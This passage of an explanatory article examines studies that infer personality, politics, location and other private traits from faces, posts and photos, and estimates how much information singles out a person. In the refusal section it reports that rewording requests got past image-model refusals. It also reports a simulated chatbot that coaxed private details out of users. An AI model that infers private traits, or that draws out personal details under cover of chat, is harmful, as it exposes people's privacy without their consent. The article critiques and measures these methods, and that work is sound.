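Comparing the top and bottom fifths makes the scores look more useful than they are. The regression weights are those that best fit the outcome, so the top fifth would do better even if the scores were random numbers. With tens of thousands of graduates, chance alone probably can't explain the gaps in first pay, but it could explain some of the other gaps. For pay growth among women, none of the five traits was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In a subsample of 217 women from top schools, the gap in first pay was about 16%, although no single trait had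 an effect distinguishable from zero.

Even real associations explain very little. On their own, the five scores accounted for 0.1% of the variance in school rank among men and 1.2% among women. The researchers say that most of the variation in careers remains unexplained, and note that employers also rely on school rank, another weak predictor.

Revelio Labs, a data company, estimated the men's pay from their job title, employer, location and seniority, so the figures miss many differences between colleagues in the same job. The photos may also be too recent. The men were 30 on average when they graduated, but an algorithm estimated their age in the photos at 34. If many of them posed after starting the job whose pay the photo is supposed to predict, success may have affected the picture, for example by giving them a more confident expression.

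Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, states that the graduates took no personality assessments and that the method had been validated on other datasets. The graduates' scores therefore could not be checked against their own answers. This leaves open whether the Photo Big 5 measures personality in LinkedIn photos of American MBA graduates, most of which differ from photos of Russian-speaking volunteers with neutral expressions.

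Guenzel and colleagues offer indirect evidence by comparing LinkedIn photos of 273 people with student directory photos of the same people, taken on average eight years earlier. A one-point difference in the directory score went with a difference of 0.57 to 0.69 points in the LinkedIn score, depending on the trait. The scores are therefore fairly stable, but a score based on jaw width would be stable too. The researchers also report slopes of 0.93 to 0.96 when they force the fitted line through zero. Those slopes aren't evidence of stability, because the scores average about 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.12, and two unrelated sets of scores like that would give a slope of about 0.95.

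The correlations between traits give reason to doubt the photo scores. Among Kachur's male volunteers, those who described themselves as agreeable also tended to describe themselves as conscientious (r = 0.41), extraverted (0.32) and open (0.20). In the photo scores of the male graduates, the same correlations are −0.30, −0.40 and −0.51. MBA graduates may well differ from the volunteers, but that would not easily explain why all three correlations reverse. More likely, at least one of the scores, probably agreeableness, measures something other than the trait it is named after. The women's scores show fewer reversals.

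### Chatbots judging faces

General-purpose chatbots will also judge character from a face, although nobody trained them on photographs paired with questionnaires. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, showed four models pairs of computer-generated faces. Earlier researchers had collected people's ratings of many faces, worked out which features made a face look competent or trustworthy, and altered faces to strengthen or weaken those features. The two faces in each pair differed by 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations in how competent or how trustworthy they were designed to look.

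The models had to say which person was more competent, or which was less so. In another experiment they had to choose a university president, a start-up to invest in and a manager for a retirement portfolio. The table gives the share of answers that favoured the face people would rate as more competent:

| Model | Competence | Hiring and investment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 97% |
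| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 89% |

GPT-5, the more advanced of the two OpenAI models, relied on looks more heavily than GPT-4o. With the most similar pairs of faces, GPT-5 picked the more competent-looking face 91% of the time when making hiring and investment choices, while GPT-4o's choices were no different from chance.

GPT-4o was the only model that Lehr and his co-authors asked about crime. They asked it which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking or to run a Ponzi scheme. It chose the less trustworthy-looking face 69% of the time, rising to 91% for the most different pairs and falling to 53%, about chance, for the most similar. The researchers had first tested a larger set of accusations and dropped those that GPT-4o refused to respond to. They also told the models to follow their instincts when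 uncertain. The experiment therefore shows what a model does when a user pushes it to choose, and is weaker evidence about how it would treat a photo attached to a long job application.

The percentages measure only agreement with human impressions. The faces don't belong to real people, so there is no true answer to measure accuracy against. GPT-4o also tended to agree with people about rhesus macaques. In 66% of 150 trials, it judged the monkey that people had rated as nicer to be more trustworthy.

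### The physiognomy objection

Physiognomy, the practice of reading character from facial appearance, goes back at least to Aristotle's time. The captain of the *Beagle* nearly turned Charles Darwin away because he thought a man with a nose like Darwin's would lack determination. Alexander Todorov, a psychologist who also worked on the eyeshadow survey, argues in Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* that research on faces has revived the practice. His objection has four premises, some better supported than others.

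One premise of guessing personality from a face is that people agree about faces, which holds for averages over many raters but only loosely for any two people. People form an impression in less than a tenth of a second, and their average ratings are consistent enough for researchers to build "competent" faces from them. A study by Kramer of the University of Lincoln, described by PsyPost, found that ChatGPT's ratings generally match these averages too. Individuals agree much less. In Lehr and colleagues' comparison, how competent a face's features looked explained 81% of the variance in GPT-4o's ratings but under 4% of the variance in people's. Research reported by Chicago Booth likewise found that, for complex judgements, the rater's own characteristics and biases matter more than the face.

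People can agree about what a face shows and still be wrong. If a hundred interviewers all believe that close-set eyes are a sign of dishonesty, they will agree about every applicant even if the belief is false. Todorov argues that guesses from faces are barely better than chance and depend on which photo people see. In one of his examples, people who guessed from dating photos whether someone was rich or poor were right about 57% of the time, but only 51.5% of the time when the photos were taken under standardised conditions.

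A model trained on people's impressions of faces learns those impressions, including any stereotypes in them. In 2020, Safra, Chevallier, Grèzes and Baumard trained an algorithm to rate the trustworthiness of faces and applied it to portraits painted between 1500 and 2000. The ratings rose over the centuries, which they took as evidence that people had come to trust each other more. Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, replies that methodological and analytical problems confound this conclusion, and draws a parallel with physiognomy. Another possible explanation is that sitters began to smile or painters began to soften faces, which would raise the ratings even if people trusted each other no more than before.

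Lehr and his co-authors think chatbots most likely picked up such impressions from text, since writers describe people they find shifty or capable and are themselves influenced by faces. They can't rule out that the models also saw labelled photographs. Datta and colleagues, whose experiment showed how image generators depict "gay" and "straight" faces, found similar stereotyping when they studied criminality.

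The last premise is about life outcomes, which may depend on how others respond to a person's face. Todorov notes that people tend to vote for politicians who look competent, invest in people who look trustworthy, and give harsher sentences to people who do not. Recruiters also see photos on LinkedIn. If they prefer candidates who look energetic, a score that detects energetic looks will predict pay, even if the score is unrelated to how energetic the candidates are. Guenzel and colleagues controlled for attractiveness, but not for looking competent or trustworthy. They accept that how others respond to a person's face may shape personality, but leave the causes to other researchers.

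These premises undermine any attempt to infer character from impressions, and they plausibly explain the Photo Big 5 results without involving personality. They do not refute Kachur's study, because his network was trained on what people said about themselves, not on strangers' opinions of them.

### Better than chance, and use in hiring

The photos do contain some information about personality, since faces predict self-reports better than chance. In Kachur's test, the 95% confidence interval lies above zero for every trait and both sexes. But as in the political studies, accuracy above chance does not show that the information is in the facial features. Todorov notes that in one study that claimed to detect criminality, the sample pictures showed "criminals" in T-shirts and "non-criminals" in suits. Kachur's cropped greyscale faces remove cues that obvious, but a correlation of 0.24 could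 still come from many smaller ones.

Kachur and colleagues argue that their network does better than the average stranger who meets a person face to face, because strangers' ratings correlate with self-reports at between −0.01 and 0.29. The comparison is fair for averages, but it also shows how poor first impressions are. Ratings by close relatives and colleagues correlate at 0.30 to 0.49. Guenzel and colleagues call the network's accuracy comparable to that of peers such as co-workers, which they put at 0.30 to 0.41, but only its predictions of conscientiousness reach that range.

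An employer would probably care most about conscientiousness, the trait the network predicts best, with a correlation of about 0.35. If 500 people apply for a job and the employer keeps the 100 with the highest face scores, about 36 of those 100 would be among the 100 applicants who rate themselves most conscientious, assuming both kinds of score follow bell curves. Choosing at random would give about 20. About 30 of the 100 kept would rate themselves less conscientious than the average applicant. At the mean correlation of 0.24, the 36 would fall to about 30. A large firm might find this small advantage worthwhile because processing photos costs little, but even at a correlation of 0.35, about 64 of the 100 applicants who rate themselves most conscientious would be rejected because of their faces.

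Companies have already sold assessments of this general kind. Slides by Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) for *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* cite the recruitment company HireVue, which said its algorithmic assessments of video interviews gave "excellent insight" into personality traits and other attributes. Video includes speech and behaviour, so correlations found in still photos do not show how well such a product works. The algorithms are mostly proprietary, which makes them hard to check. The technology site Gizmodo, which called the Photo Big 5 "AI phrenology", points to investigations that found commercial personality tools extremely unreliable.

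Guenzel and colleagues argue that a photo is harder to fake than a questionnaire, which applicants can answer strategically when a job is at stake. They expect, though, that people would start altering their pictures, or even their faces, if employers widely adopted the method. They also state that their paper does not advocate using it to screen applicants. An employer could adjust the scores so that equal shares of each race and sex pass, but this would not help a white man whom the software rejects in favour of other white men because of his face. If he worked for years at becoming more reliable, his face might not show it, and the software would reject him again.

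## Inferring traits from posts, likes and everyday photos

An attacker can also learn about people from what they write, what they like online and what surrounds them in their photos, without needing a picture of their faces. Psychologists call this behavioural residue, which the review *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* describes as the traces people leave without meaning to.

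### Facebook Likes

In the best-known early study, from 2013, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel analysed the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes the method. The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,000 things to like, such as books, sports and websites, and entered a 1 wherever a person had liked something. They reduced the table to 100 numbers per person using singular value decomposition, which finds groups of columns that tend to go together. For example, if a hunting magazine and a country singer share many fans, liking either one can raise the same number. They then fitted a regression to those numbers, as in the face studies.

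The regression correctly ordered 85% of Democrat–Republican pairs, compared with 72% of liberal–conservative pairs for Kosinski's dating-site faces. Under the same assumptions that converted 72% of pairs to 66% of individuals classified correctly, 85% converts to about 77%. Personality was harder to predict, with correlations with questionnaire scores ranging from 0.29 for conscientiousness to 0.43 for openness. Even at 0.43, the predicted scores would correctly rank two random people on openness only about 64% of the time.

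Income was about as predictable as openness. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) estimated income from the Likes and status updates of 2,623 Americans. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with income, explaining 18% of the variance. Adding demographic information raised the correlation to 0.49.

### Personal facts in Reddit comments

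Methods like these need thousands of people whose traits the researcher already knows, but a language model needs only a prompt, because its training text links many words to the kinds of people who use them. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested nine models on 520 real Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. The models gave three ranked guesses for each of eight attributes. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was correct 85.5% of the time, and its three guesses included the correct answer 95.2% of the time.

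| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

One example in the paper starts with a comment about a commute, whose writer complains of always getting stuck "waiting for a hook turn". In a hook turn, a driver turns right from the left-hand lane, and Melbourne is known for it. GPT-4 picked out the phrase, linked it to Melbourne and gave that city as the writer's location. The word "commute" helps too, because a tourist might come across a hook turn but would not wait at the same intersection every working day. A few other places have hook turns, so the answer is only probable, but two words have ruled out most of the world. (The researchers wrote the comment themselves, basing it on real ones, to protect the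 users.)

The researchers also labelled the profiles themselves, which took about 112 hours. They estimate that a model can do the same work in 1/240 of the time, or about 28 minutes, at 1/100 of the cost. The researchers could see which forum each comment came from and search the web for difficult cases, while the models had only the comments.

Nobody asked the Reddit users whether the labels were right, so a correct answer means that GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader. Both could have taken a joke seriously. The labellers also had to find a clue before they could assign a label. Of the 4,160 possible facts about 520 people (eight attributes each), the test used only the 1,066 labels that the researchers were at least quite certain of. The 85.5% applies to that quarter, so it does not mean that GPT-4 can work out 85% of what an attacker might want to know about a random user, especially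 as the researchers had chosen forums where people were likely to reveal personal details.

A chatbot could also try to draw out personal information. Staab and colleagues simulated one that made friendly conversation while trying to learn a user's location, age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and 20 fictional users, whom the researchers had told to keep these details private. The chatbot inferred 59.2% of the details correctly.

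### Political leaning from what people write

In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could infer party, which was not among the eight attributes, for two groups of Americans. The first was 3,511 Debate.org members who had stated that they were Republicans or Democrats. The second was 1,992 Reddit users, whom the researchers assigned to a party because other members of a conservative or a Democratic forum had upvoted their comments. The researchers left out the comments from those two forums and gave the models the rest.

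For each text, GPT-4o named a party and rated its own confidence from 1 to 5. The most accurate way to combine the answers for one person was usually to keep only the texts with that person's highest confidence rating and take the majority answer. If GPT-4o rated its confidence 2 for eight of a person's texts and 5 for the other two, only those two would count.

Lee and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. With two parties of about equal size, random guessing scores 0.5, and the F1 score is usually close to the share of people labelled correctly. GPT-4o scored 0.69 on Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit from texts outside the politics category, and 0.75 and 0.83 from political texts. The 0.69 is only slightly better than the 66% estimated for faces, and both figures exclude people on neither side.

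The Reddit score is higher perhaps partly because people who win approval in a partisan forum hold stronger views than most. Human readers also found these people easy to classify, averaging 85% accuracy.

Some of these "non-political" texts were arguably political, because whoever started a debate on Debate.org chose its category, so an argument about abortion could count as health. GPT-4o did nearly as well on religion (0.74) as on politics (0.75), and worse on sports, music, fashion and films. However, accuracy stayed well above chance when Lee and colleagues used other classifiers to remove texts with political content. The words associated with confident answers included "Tesla", "Taylor Swift" and "minimum wage". Both parties used "minimum wage" about equally often, so GPT-4o must have responded to more than how often each party uses a word.

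GPT-4o's confidence ratings would help an attacker who acts only on the guesses with the highest ratings. The model scored above 0.8 on the texts where its confidence rating was highest and about 0.5, no better than chance, where it was lowest.

### Personality from what people write

Language models do worse on personality. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), Peters and Matz gave Facebook status updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' own scores. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (2025), Marengo, Montag and Settanni repeated the test with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two years of posts by 1,214 Italians. They asked each model ten times for each person and year, and averaged the answers. The table compares their results with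 a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues of older methods, which were trained on people with known scores. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* gives the figures.

| Trait | Older trained methods (r) | GPT-4o and Gemini combined (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.27 |
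| Agreeableness | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Neuroticism | 0.33 | 0.18 |

The Italian figures are corrected for the unreliability of the questionnaire, which had only two questions per trait. The correction divides each correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. For agreeableness the reliability was 0.32, so a measured correlation of 0.14 became 0.24. The corrected figure is the better estimate of how much the posts reveal about the trait, but it is rough because the reliability is so low. Marengo and colleagues also removed the influence of age and sex, which could explain part of the gap between the columns.

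The two models' scores correlated much more strongly with each other than with people's self-reports. For extraversion, the correlation was 0.83 between the models but only 0.27 with self-reports, even after the correction. Agreement between the models is therefore poor evidence of accuracy, as it is when strangers judge faces.

An attacker also cannot easily tell which personality guesses are accurate. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a study by Piastra and Catellani in which ChatGPT-4's estimates from written text correlated with Big Five scores at about 0.25 to 0.40, but its stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. Confidence was a useful guide for guesses about political party.

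Darker traits may be no easier to detect than others, even though people who score high on them could plausibly write nastier comments. *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* (2025) compared the questionnaire scores of 114 Reddit users with nearly 57,000 of their comments, described by 224 features of language and behaviour. This early version of the study linked sadistic and psychopathic tendencies to openly toxic language. However, existing text-based measures of the Dark Triad, which comprises narcissism, Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others) and psychopathy, corresponded poorly to the questionnaires. Hedrih (2026), in *The link between dark personality traits and online toxicity is more nuanced*, reports that the published version found no association between dark traits and any of the toxicity or language features. People with darker traits did say that they behaved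 worse online.

With 224 features, about 11 would correlate with a trait at the 5% level by chance, so weak correlations can easily lose significance under a stricter test. The sample is also too small to rule out small effects, because with 114 people a correlation below about 0.18 would not be significant even in a single test.

### Rooms, signs and objects

The face studies measure a face, but a vision-language model can also use the rest of the photo. It converts the image and the prompt into the same kind of numerical units and processes them together, so it can connect a team's logo on a wall with what it learned about that team from its training text.

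*Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes a photo of a student's room with the emblem of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, on the wall. GPT-4V recognised the emblem and inferred that the student probably lived in Wisconsin. In a photo of a kitchen, a sheet of paper was too small to read, so the model returned the coordinates of the area to enlarge. Software zoomed in, and the paper turned out to be a Colorado tax form. Automatic zooming raised accuracy on precise location from 59.2% to 65.8%.

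The test photos came from Reddit, and most did not show people. Annotators labelled them using only the image and web searches, then discarded any label that the poster's comments contradicted. That left 554 labels for attributes such as sex, age, income and location. The best of seven models got 77.6% right, and the models worked about 480 times faster than people and 117 times more cheaply. Checking the labels against comments makes them more trustworthy, but it could not catch a wrong label if the poster had never mentioned the subject. Like the test on Reddit comments, this one covered only what a human could work out.

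Rooms also contain clues to personality. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes a study in which Gosling, Ko, Mannarelli and Morris sent observers into offices while the occupants were out. On average, neatness went with conscientiousness, and distinctive or unconventional decoration went with openness, though a desk may be neat only because a cleaner tidied it.

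For *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 Chinese users about their experiences. One said a model had named their street from a photo of a pigeon. Another said a model had mistaken them for an engineer. These accounts show what surprises people, but not how often the models are right. One participant also suspected that a model had read the location data stored with their photos, in which case it could have identified the location without interpreting the scene.

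### Everyday videos

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, collected 508 videos that 58 people in China had posted online. Seven models and 60 human judges tried to infer seven attributes of each video's creator. The researchers call the models "superhuman" because the best model beat the judges on every attribute. For example, GPT-4o mini was right about occupation 77% of the time, compared with 30% for the judges.

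However, GPT-4o mini answered "unknown" in 96.5% of cases, so it gave the right occupation in fewer than 3% of all cases. The researchers acknowledge that no model combined high accuracy with frequent answers. The table shows results on full videos for Alibaba's qwen-vl-max, which answered more often than most models. The third column is its accuracy multiplied by the share of videos it answered for.

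| Attribute | Right when it answered | No answer | Right across all videos | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 79% | 26% | 59% | 67% |
| Age group | 50% | 19% | 40% | 56% |
| Marital status | 67% | 63% | 24% | 48% |
| Location | 37% | 26% | 28% | 31% |
| Occupation | 35% | 24% | 27% | 30% |
| Education | 36% | 29% | 25% | 38% |
| Income bracket | 18% | 26% | 14% | 23% |

The judges could also answer "unknown", but they did so only for location, about a third of the time. Comparing the last two columns favors the judges somewhat, because people who always answer are sometimes right by luck. Among the 63 people the researchers first recruited, 62% were women, so always answering "woman" would have come close to the judges' 67%. Even so, the comparison gives little support to the word "superhuman". But the models can answer selectively, which suits an attacker who has millions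 of videos and doesn't mind which people he learns about.

Two of the researchers' cases show how much the evidence can vary. In one, a model relied on a stereotype to infer that the person filming stone railings and reflections in water was a woman, because the camera moved slowly and stayed low, and that she was single, because nobody else appeared. In the other, it inferred that the person filming was an engineer from a video that examined a shopping mall's air conditioning and whose stated purpose was professional learning, which is close to a statement of occupation.

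A model's own explanation is an unreliable way to tell these apart. Zhang and colleagues asked models which objects had mattered, then obscured those objects and asked again. The explanations matched the effect of obscuring the objects well for gender, but often did not for other attributes. Mobile phones, which appear in many of the videos, made answers less accurate even when a model cited them as important.

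### How often models refuse

A refusal differs from an "unknown" because a model that refuses may well be able to answer. In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this difference on more than 50 models. They invented 40 people and gave each ten images, along with details such as addresses and travel plans. The models had to link scattered clues about the same person and infer further facts from them.

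| Model | Right overall | Right when it answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 87% | 88% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 87% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 92% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 91% | 45% |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o had the lowest overall scores here but were the most accurate when they answered. GPT-5 refused 30% of questions at its lowest reasoning setting and 68% at its highest. At the medium setting, it refused 56% of the Chinese questions and 43% of the English ones. Accuracy would probably be lower on real photo albums, because the researchers planted clues that made every puzzle solvable.

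Models used to refuse requests about text less often than requests about images. In Staab and colleagues' test on text, the refusal rate ranged from 0% to 10.7% depending on the company. At the company with the highest rate, many refusals concerned comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different filter. For images, Tömekçe and colleagues found that some models refused up to 54.5% of plain requests, but rewording the request easily got around this. Refusals may therefore stop a curious neighbour, but they would hardly stop anyone prepared to rephrase a question or download Qwen3-VL, whose weights are public.

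### Why accuracy on place says little about personality

A comment or photo sometimes nearly states a person's location, age or sex, and a model with enough general knowledge will recognise the clue, even if it is a single phrase. To judge how agreeable someone is, a model has to add up many weak clues, most of which also fit disagreeable people. In the caption of Walter Dunn's photo, the beard suggests his age, and the feed company and wooden church might lead to his county, but nothing comes close to showing whether he is prone to worry.

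Even for visible attributes, recognising that a clue exists is easier than interpreting it. In *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?*, Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models whether each of 67 private attributes was present in 8,000 photos. The models agreed most on age group, gender and hair colour, but they only had to say whether a photo showed someone's age group, for example, not which age group it was. They also found these attributes in statues, dolls and drawings. The researchers checked 50 photos where all three models had marked gender as present but the original human annotator had not, and the models were right about only 18% of them. The study gives no refusal rates.

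People don't even agree on whether a photo contains clues to vaguer attributes. In *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026), volunteers answered yes-or-no questions about what 65 photos revealed. They agreed more than 90% of the time on objective matters such as medical or financial information, but only 55% to 68% of the time on ethnicity, emotional state and lifestyle. Random answers would agree about half the time, so a benchmark for such attributes has no firm standard for scoring models.

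Personality can at least be measured with a questionnaire, but Marengo and colleagues found a reliability of 0.42 for openness. At that reliability, even perfect predictions of people's true openness would correlate with their answers at only about 0.65. The studies also count different cases, since Staab and Tömekçe drop every case in which a human found no clue, while the personality studies score everyone, including people whose posts reveal nothing.

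More capable models should help most when the inference depends on knowledge. In Staab and colleagues' test, accuracy rose from 51% for the smallest Llama 2 model to 66% for the largest, and a larger model is more likely to know that a hook turn is a driving manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. The personality results show no such rise from older trained methods to GPT-4o, although the studies used different questionnaires and stronger models have since appeared. The gain for political leaning should fall between these two, because some people nearly state their politics when arguing about religion, while others write only about football.

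A company could therefore truthfully advertise that its software infers personal attributes with 85% accuracy. If it used the software to predict which of two job applicants would describe themselves as more agreeable, it would be right about 54% of the time, based on the measured correlation of 0.14.

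## How much information it takes to single out a person

The phrase "hook turn" narrows a writer's location to a few cities but does not identify the writer. To do that, an attacker has to combine clues until only one candidate is left. Bits measure how much each clue narrows the candidates. A clue that halves their number carries one bit, and a clue that leaves a quarter of them carries two. Singling out one person among N therefore takes log₂ N bits, the number of halvings needed to get from N to one. That is about 33 bits for the world's 8.3 billion people and about 28 for the roughly 340 million people in the United States.

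According to a primer by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, a fact that is true of a share p of the population carries −log₂ p bits of information. One person in 365 has a birthday on 2 January, so that birthday carries 8.5 bits. In a population of N, a record with b bits fits about N/2ᵇ people, who form its anonymity set.

Reaching the threshold does not guarantee a unique match. In EFF's example, a postcode in Louisville, Kentucky, had 452 residents in 2007, when the threshold for identifying one person on Earth was 32.6 bits. The postcode carries 23.8 bits, a birthday 8.5 and sex 1, for a total of 33.3. EFF concludes that an observer could then probably identify the person. But if birthdays are spread evenly, an average of 0.6 other residents share the person's birthday and sex, and the chance that nobody does is only about 54%. To be 99% sure that nobody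 else fits, an attacker needs between six and seven bits more than the threshold.

### A man with a red beard

Suppose a witness describes a man in his thirties with a beard and red hair. The shares in this table are round assumptions, not survey results:

| Clue | Assumed share | Bits | People who fit, country of 340 million | People who fit, office of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1 in 2 | 1 | 170 million | 250 |
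| In his thirties | 1 in 8 | 3 | 21 million | 31 |
| Beard | 1 in 3 men | 1.6 | 7 million | 10 |
| Red hair | 1 in 64 | 6 | 110,000 | 0.16 |

The four clues add up to 11.6 bits. About 110,000 men in the whole country fit the description. But if the witness knows that the man works in a particular office of 500 people, the expected number of colleagues who also fit is 0.16, and there is an 85% chance that he is the only one.

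The calculation has to use the local share of people with each trait. In an office where one person in ten has red hair, red hair gives only 3.3 bits of information. On average, about one colleague would then also fit the description, and the chance that the man is the only one who fits falls to 35%.

### Overlapping clues and rare ones

Adding up bits works only if each clue's share is taken among the people who fit the earlier clues. The table therefore counts a beard as one man in three. Among the whole population, one person in six has a beard, which is 2.6 bits. Adding those 2.6 bits to the 1 bit for being a man would count being a man twice, because practically everyone with a beard is a man.

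EFF uses star signs to show how clues can partly overlap. Learning that someone is a Capricorn gives 3.6 bits of information on its own, but only 1.6 bits to an observer who already knows that the person was born in December, and none to one who knows the exact birthday. Many clues in an ordinary photo overlap like this. In Walter Dunn's picture, the pickup truck, the gravel road and the feed company's logo all suggest the countryside, so the logo rules out fewer people once the truck and road are known than it would alone.

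How much information a question yields can also depend on the answer. *Quantifying the information content of personal data* (Cook, 2017) gives the example of tongue rolling. If 75% of people can roll their tongues, learning that someone can do it gives 0.4 bits of information, while learning that someone cannot gives 2 bits.

How much a bodily measurement helps to single someone out depends on its accuracy as well as the rarity of the value. Adler, Youmaran and Loyka, in their slides *Information content of biometric features*, compare a height measured in a doctor's office with one estimated through a telescope. For a person 7½ feet tall, the accurate measurement gives 2.7 bits and the inaccurate one 1.1. For a person 5½ feet tall, the figures are 0.23 and 0.05. These figures are only illustrative, because people 7½ feet tall are so rare that an accurate measurement of one would give far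 more than 2.7 bits.

An average can therefore hide the people most at risk. Suppose one employee in a firm of 1,000 uses a wheelchair. Learning whether an employee uses one provides about 0.01 bits of information on average, but 10 bits for the wheelchair user, enough to single them out. The blog Low Entropy argues more broadly that entropy, or any other single statistic, is a poor basis for analysing privacy.

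### How many bits are in a face

Adler, Youmaran and Loyka, in *Towards a Measure of Biometric Feature Information*, extended this reasoning from single facts to whole sets of measurements. They define biometric information as the decrease in uncertainty about a person's identity that a set of measurements brings. Calculating it requires two distributions. The first, p, describes how one person's measurements vary from one photo to the next, and the second, q, describes how measurements vary across the population. The biometric information is the relative entropy between them:

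D(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)] dx

For every measurement x the person might produce, the formula compares its probability for that person with its probability for a random member of the population. It expresses the ratio in doublings and averages the result, weighting each measurement by how often the person produces it. If someone's measurements vary exactly as everyone else's do, the result is zero. The direction a person happens to be facing therefore adds nothing, however accurately a camera records it.

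When both distributions are bell curves and there is only one measurement, the formula becomes

D = log₂(σ_q / σ_p) + 0.72 × [(σ_p² + d²) / σ_q² − 1]

Here σ_p is the standard deviation of the person's own measurements, σ_q is that of the population, and d is the distance between the person's average and the population's. If σ_q is ten times σ_p, someone of average size has 2.6 bits of biometric information, and someone two population standard deviations from the average has 5.5 bits.

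Adler and his co-authors applied the full version to two older ways of turning a face into numbers, each using 100 features. Eigenfaces, which capture the main ways in which photos differ from one another, gave an average of 45.0 bits. Fisher features, which are designed to vary little with lighting and expression, gave 37.0. Together, the two sets gave 55.6 bits, far less than their sum of 82, because both sets largely measure the same things.

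Forty-five bits would be enough to tell apart 35 trillion people, but the data consisted of 18 frontal photos of each of 16 people. Identifying one person among 16 takes only 4 bits, so the other 41 come from assuming that the features follow bell curves far beyond anything in the sample. Eighteen photos are also too few to show how 100 features vary together in one person, so the researchers had to set most of those relationships to zero to stop the estimate from growing without limit.

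Adler and colleagues also roughly checked their estimate against tests of commercial software from 2002 and 2006. They extrapolated how large a gallery could grow before each of the three best algorithms identified only half of the people in it. The sizes ranged from 2.3 million to 167 million people, or 21 to 27 bits. They infer that the algorithms used only half to two-thirds of the information in a face, but an equally good explanation is that their estimate of that information was too high.

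*How Unique Is a Face* (Balazia, Happy and colleagues, 2021) reports that published estimates of the entropy of a face range from 2.6 to 55 bits. The lower figure would distinguish about six people. The paper's own experiments, with six neural networks and four collections of photos, suggest why the estimates differ so much. Faces were more distinctive in a collection of 40 people photographed in a laboratory than in one of 10,347 people from a film website, and a network trained on faces separated people better than networks trained on general images. Each estimate depends on the photos and the software used to measure them, as well as on the faces themselves.

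### How many faces a system can keep apart

Another approach is to estimate how many people a network can distinguish before their descriptors overlap. *On the Capacity of Face Representation* (Gong, Boddeti and Jain, 2017) models the descriptors of all faces as filling one large ellipsoid, and the descriptors of each person's photos as filling a small one inside it. Dividing the large volume by the small one gives an upper limit on the number of people the network can distinguish. If descriptors varied ten times as much across the population as across one person's photos, in each of four independent directions, the limit would be 10⁴, or 10,000 people.

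The size of the small ellipsoids depends on how often the operator will tolerate accepting a stranger. A stricter limit requires more space around each person, so fewer people fit. For photos taken in uncontrolled conditions, the results were:

| False acceptances allowed | FaceNet, at most | SphereFace, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27,000 people (15 bits) | 84,000 people (16 bits) |
| 0.1% | 2,200 people (11 bits) | 3,600 people (12 bits) |

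At a false acceptance rate of 0.001%, FaceNet's limit falls to 16 people. Even these limits are optimistic. When Gong and colleagues tested FaceNet on 3,531 people at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, it recognised only 43% of pairs of images of the same person. John Daugman of Cambridge University, who developed the standard method of iris recognition, calls the packing limit an extreme upper bound because the ellipsoids of real people can overlap.

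The methods behind the 16-bit and 45-bit estimates are closely related. Averaging the bell-curve formula over the whole population roughly cancels its second term and leaves the logarithm of how much more the population varies than one person does. With several features, this is the logarithm of a ratio of volumes. Most of the gap between the estimates must therefore come from the inputs. Adler's photos were all frontal and came from a handful of people, while Gong's varied in pose and lighting, which enlarges each person's ellipsoid. Gong and his co-authors also enlarged the ellipsoids to limit false acceptances. Using an easier collection of photos was enough to raise FaceNet's limit at 0.1% from 2,200 people to about 350,000.

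*Non-Colliding Biometric Identities for Digital Entities* (2026) gives a much higher estimate, calculating that a descriptor space has room for at least 74 billion identities, or 36 bits. This figure is for artificial identities, which a designer can place wherever there is space. At the threshold used, two descriptors placed at random would match about once in 74 billion comparisons, but the paper puts the false acceptance rate for real faces at about one in 50,000. Descriptors of real faces cluster together, so a system can tell apart far fewer people than the number of descriptors that would fit.

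### Irises and the latest face tests

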